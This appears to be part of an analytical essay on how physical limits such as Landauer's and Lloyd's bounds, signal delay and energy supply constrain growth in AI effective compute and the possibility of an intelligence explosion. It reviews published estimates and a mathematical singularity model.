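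Signal delay matters most when each step of a computation needs a result from far away. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, at 10 centimeters wide, could change each bit about 10^10 times before a signal crossed it, so its parts would have to work mostly in parallel. Shrinking it would shorten the delay, but only until it became a black hole at a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 meters.

Signal delay also ends any chain in which each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the 45th must take less than two microseconds, which is too short for any signal to cross the data center.

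### How far present chips are from the limits

The H100 performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Lloyd's limit for one kilogram is 5 × 10^35 times as high. Since each arithmetic operation takes thousands of elementary logical operations, a fairer ratio is about 10^32, or 10^21 for ordinary matter.

Energy efficiency is a more useful comparison, because power and cooling limit what data centers can run. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a figure of about 10^13 operations per joule for chips at the time. If an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, Landauer's limit allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, three million times as many.

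The limit for present technology is much closer. Ho and colleagues studied CMOS, the transistor circuitry used in nearly all chips, and estimated a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, only about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to store a bit reliably, each operation switches at least 30 or so transistors, and the wires between them use energy too. Graphics chips had been doubling in efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. The estimate leaves out reversible circuits and is very uncertain. For transistor switching alone, the high end of the estimated range is more than 3,000 times the low end.

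Engineers have a mixed record of predicting practical limits. Markov gives the example of the 193-nanometer light used to print chips. A standard rule of optics implied that it could not print 65-nanometer features, but manufacturers altered their masks to compensate for the blurring and eventually used the same light for 14-nanometer chips. Processor speeds, however, reached only 3 to 4 billion cycles per second, not the 10 billion in an industry forecast. In 2004, Intel cancelled a processor designed to run at 4 billion cycles per second because it was too hard to cool.

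### How much effective compute could grow

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that effective compute could rise by roughly 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the midpoint of that range, 25 orders of magnitude, is about 83 doublings.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Doublings | Main delay |
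|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 (range 9 to 15) | 40 | Months to train a model |
| Better chips | 6 | 20 | Months to update factories and print chips |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 17 | Years to build factories |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | 9 more | 30 | |

Software alone accounts for 12 orders of magnitude. Better chips bring the total to 18. More chips bring it to 23 if they run on energy captured on Earth, or 32 if they use all the Sun's output.

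The software estimate is the least certain. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore gain five orders of magnitude, if their operations are equally useful. Forethought then added four to ten more because an AI system could have better data and better algorithms than a brain. These numbers don't follow from any law of physics, and the ends of the range differ by a factor of a million.

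The estimate for better chips relies on Landauer's limit, which is well established, and on a rough guess at how many bits each operation erases. Ho and colleagues think CMOS allows a 200-fold gain, which would cover about two of the six orders of magnitude. The other four would need a different technology. Reversible computing could allow gains beyond all six.

In its analysis of how far chip production could grow, Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising this share 100-fold and capturing 3,000 times as much energy through solar power on Earth would allow a 300,000-fold increase. The last nine orders of magnitude have the firmest physical basis because the Sun's total output is known precisely, but reaching them would require capturing nearly all the sunlight that now escapes into space.

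Davidson and colleagues note that effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, a rate at which 25 orders of magnitude of growth would take 25 years. They think a doubling time of about a day is conceivable, partly because fruit flies, which have tiny brains, can multiply almost that fast. The same growth would then take 83 days. They present this as a theoretical possibility and don't forecast the actual maximum speed.

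### Can energy limits rule out a singularity?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive conditions under which capability cannot become infinite in finite time. In their model, capability I satisfies

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t).

Here φ(t) is the most processing the hardware can supply at time t, and Φ(I) measures how much a system with capability I gains from it. Landauer's principle limits φ, since P watts at temperature T can erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits per second. Slow memory or data connections can lower the limit further. A singularity is impossible if:

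- the hardware supplies a finite amount of processing in any finite period, and
- the integral of 1/Φ(I) from the starting capability to infinity is infinite, as it is when Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I.

This is the integral test for growth equations, with processing in place of time. If the integral is infinite, reaching infinite capability would take infinite processing.

The first condition is easy to meet, since even exponentially growing power satisfies it. The second is much harder to meet and isn't a law of physics. If Φ(I) = I², for example, a singularity is possible in the model even with constant power. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, better algorithms alone can cause a singularity with fixed resources.

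The model also assumes a maximum gain in capability per erased bit. Better algorithms might raise that maximum, and a reversible computer would erase few bits.

Another problem is that Jafari and colleagues measure capability on a scale where it could never become infinite, even without physical limits. The scale compares a system's errors on a fixed set of benchmarks with the lowest errors possible. If the errors start at twice the minimum, capability can rise by at most ln 2, or 0.69.

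### A distant ceiling

A simpler argument rules out unbounded speed on fixed resources. If there is a limit on how densely information can be stored, a computer of a given size and energy can perform only a limited number of operations per second, and its memory can hold only a finite number of programs. So for any given task, at least one of those programs is the best.

This limit still leaves room for large gains from self-improvement. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about 10 of the 83 doublings, leaving 73, and a millionfold increase would leave 63. The limit would therefore hardly affect the early part of an intelligence explosion.

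The distance to the limit also doesn't mean that AI systems will get near it. Davidson and colleagues say diminishing returns or regulation could stop progress much sooner, and in one of their scenarios, rapid software progress slows after only three orders of magnitude.

### Does more hardware count as more speed?

Two kilograms of matter can perform twice as many operations per second as one, so adding matter and energy increases total computing power, but it speeds up only some tasks. A thousand chips can test a thousand designs in the time one chip takes to test one, but they can't speed up a million-step calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Adding hardware also doesn't improve the program itself.

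Of the 32 orders of magnitude in the largest estimate, 18 come from doing more computation with each joule and 14 from using more joules. With a fixed energy supply, the limit is therefore about 60 doublings. Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement excludes buying hardware. But if AI systems designed robots that built chip factories, the new chips could run more AI designers, and Davidson and colleagues count this as a separate feedback loop.

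Signals also take longer to cross a larger computer. If a computer's parts surrounded the Sun at the Earth's distance, a signal moving at the speed of light would take about 17 minutes to get from one side to the other.

Even an unlimited supply of matter would not allow exponential growth forever. In t years, nobody can gather resources from more than t light-years away. If matter is spread evenly through space, the amount within reach grows in proportion to t³, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Once computers used their matter and energy as efficiently as physics allows, total computing power could grow no faster than t³. It could still grow without bound, but even at the maximum rate, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the one before.
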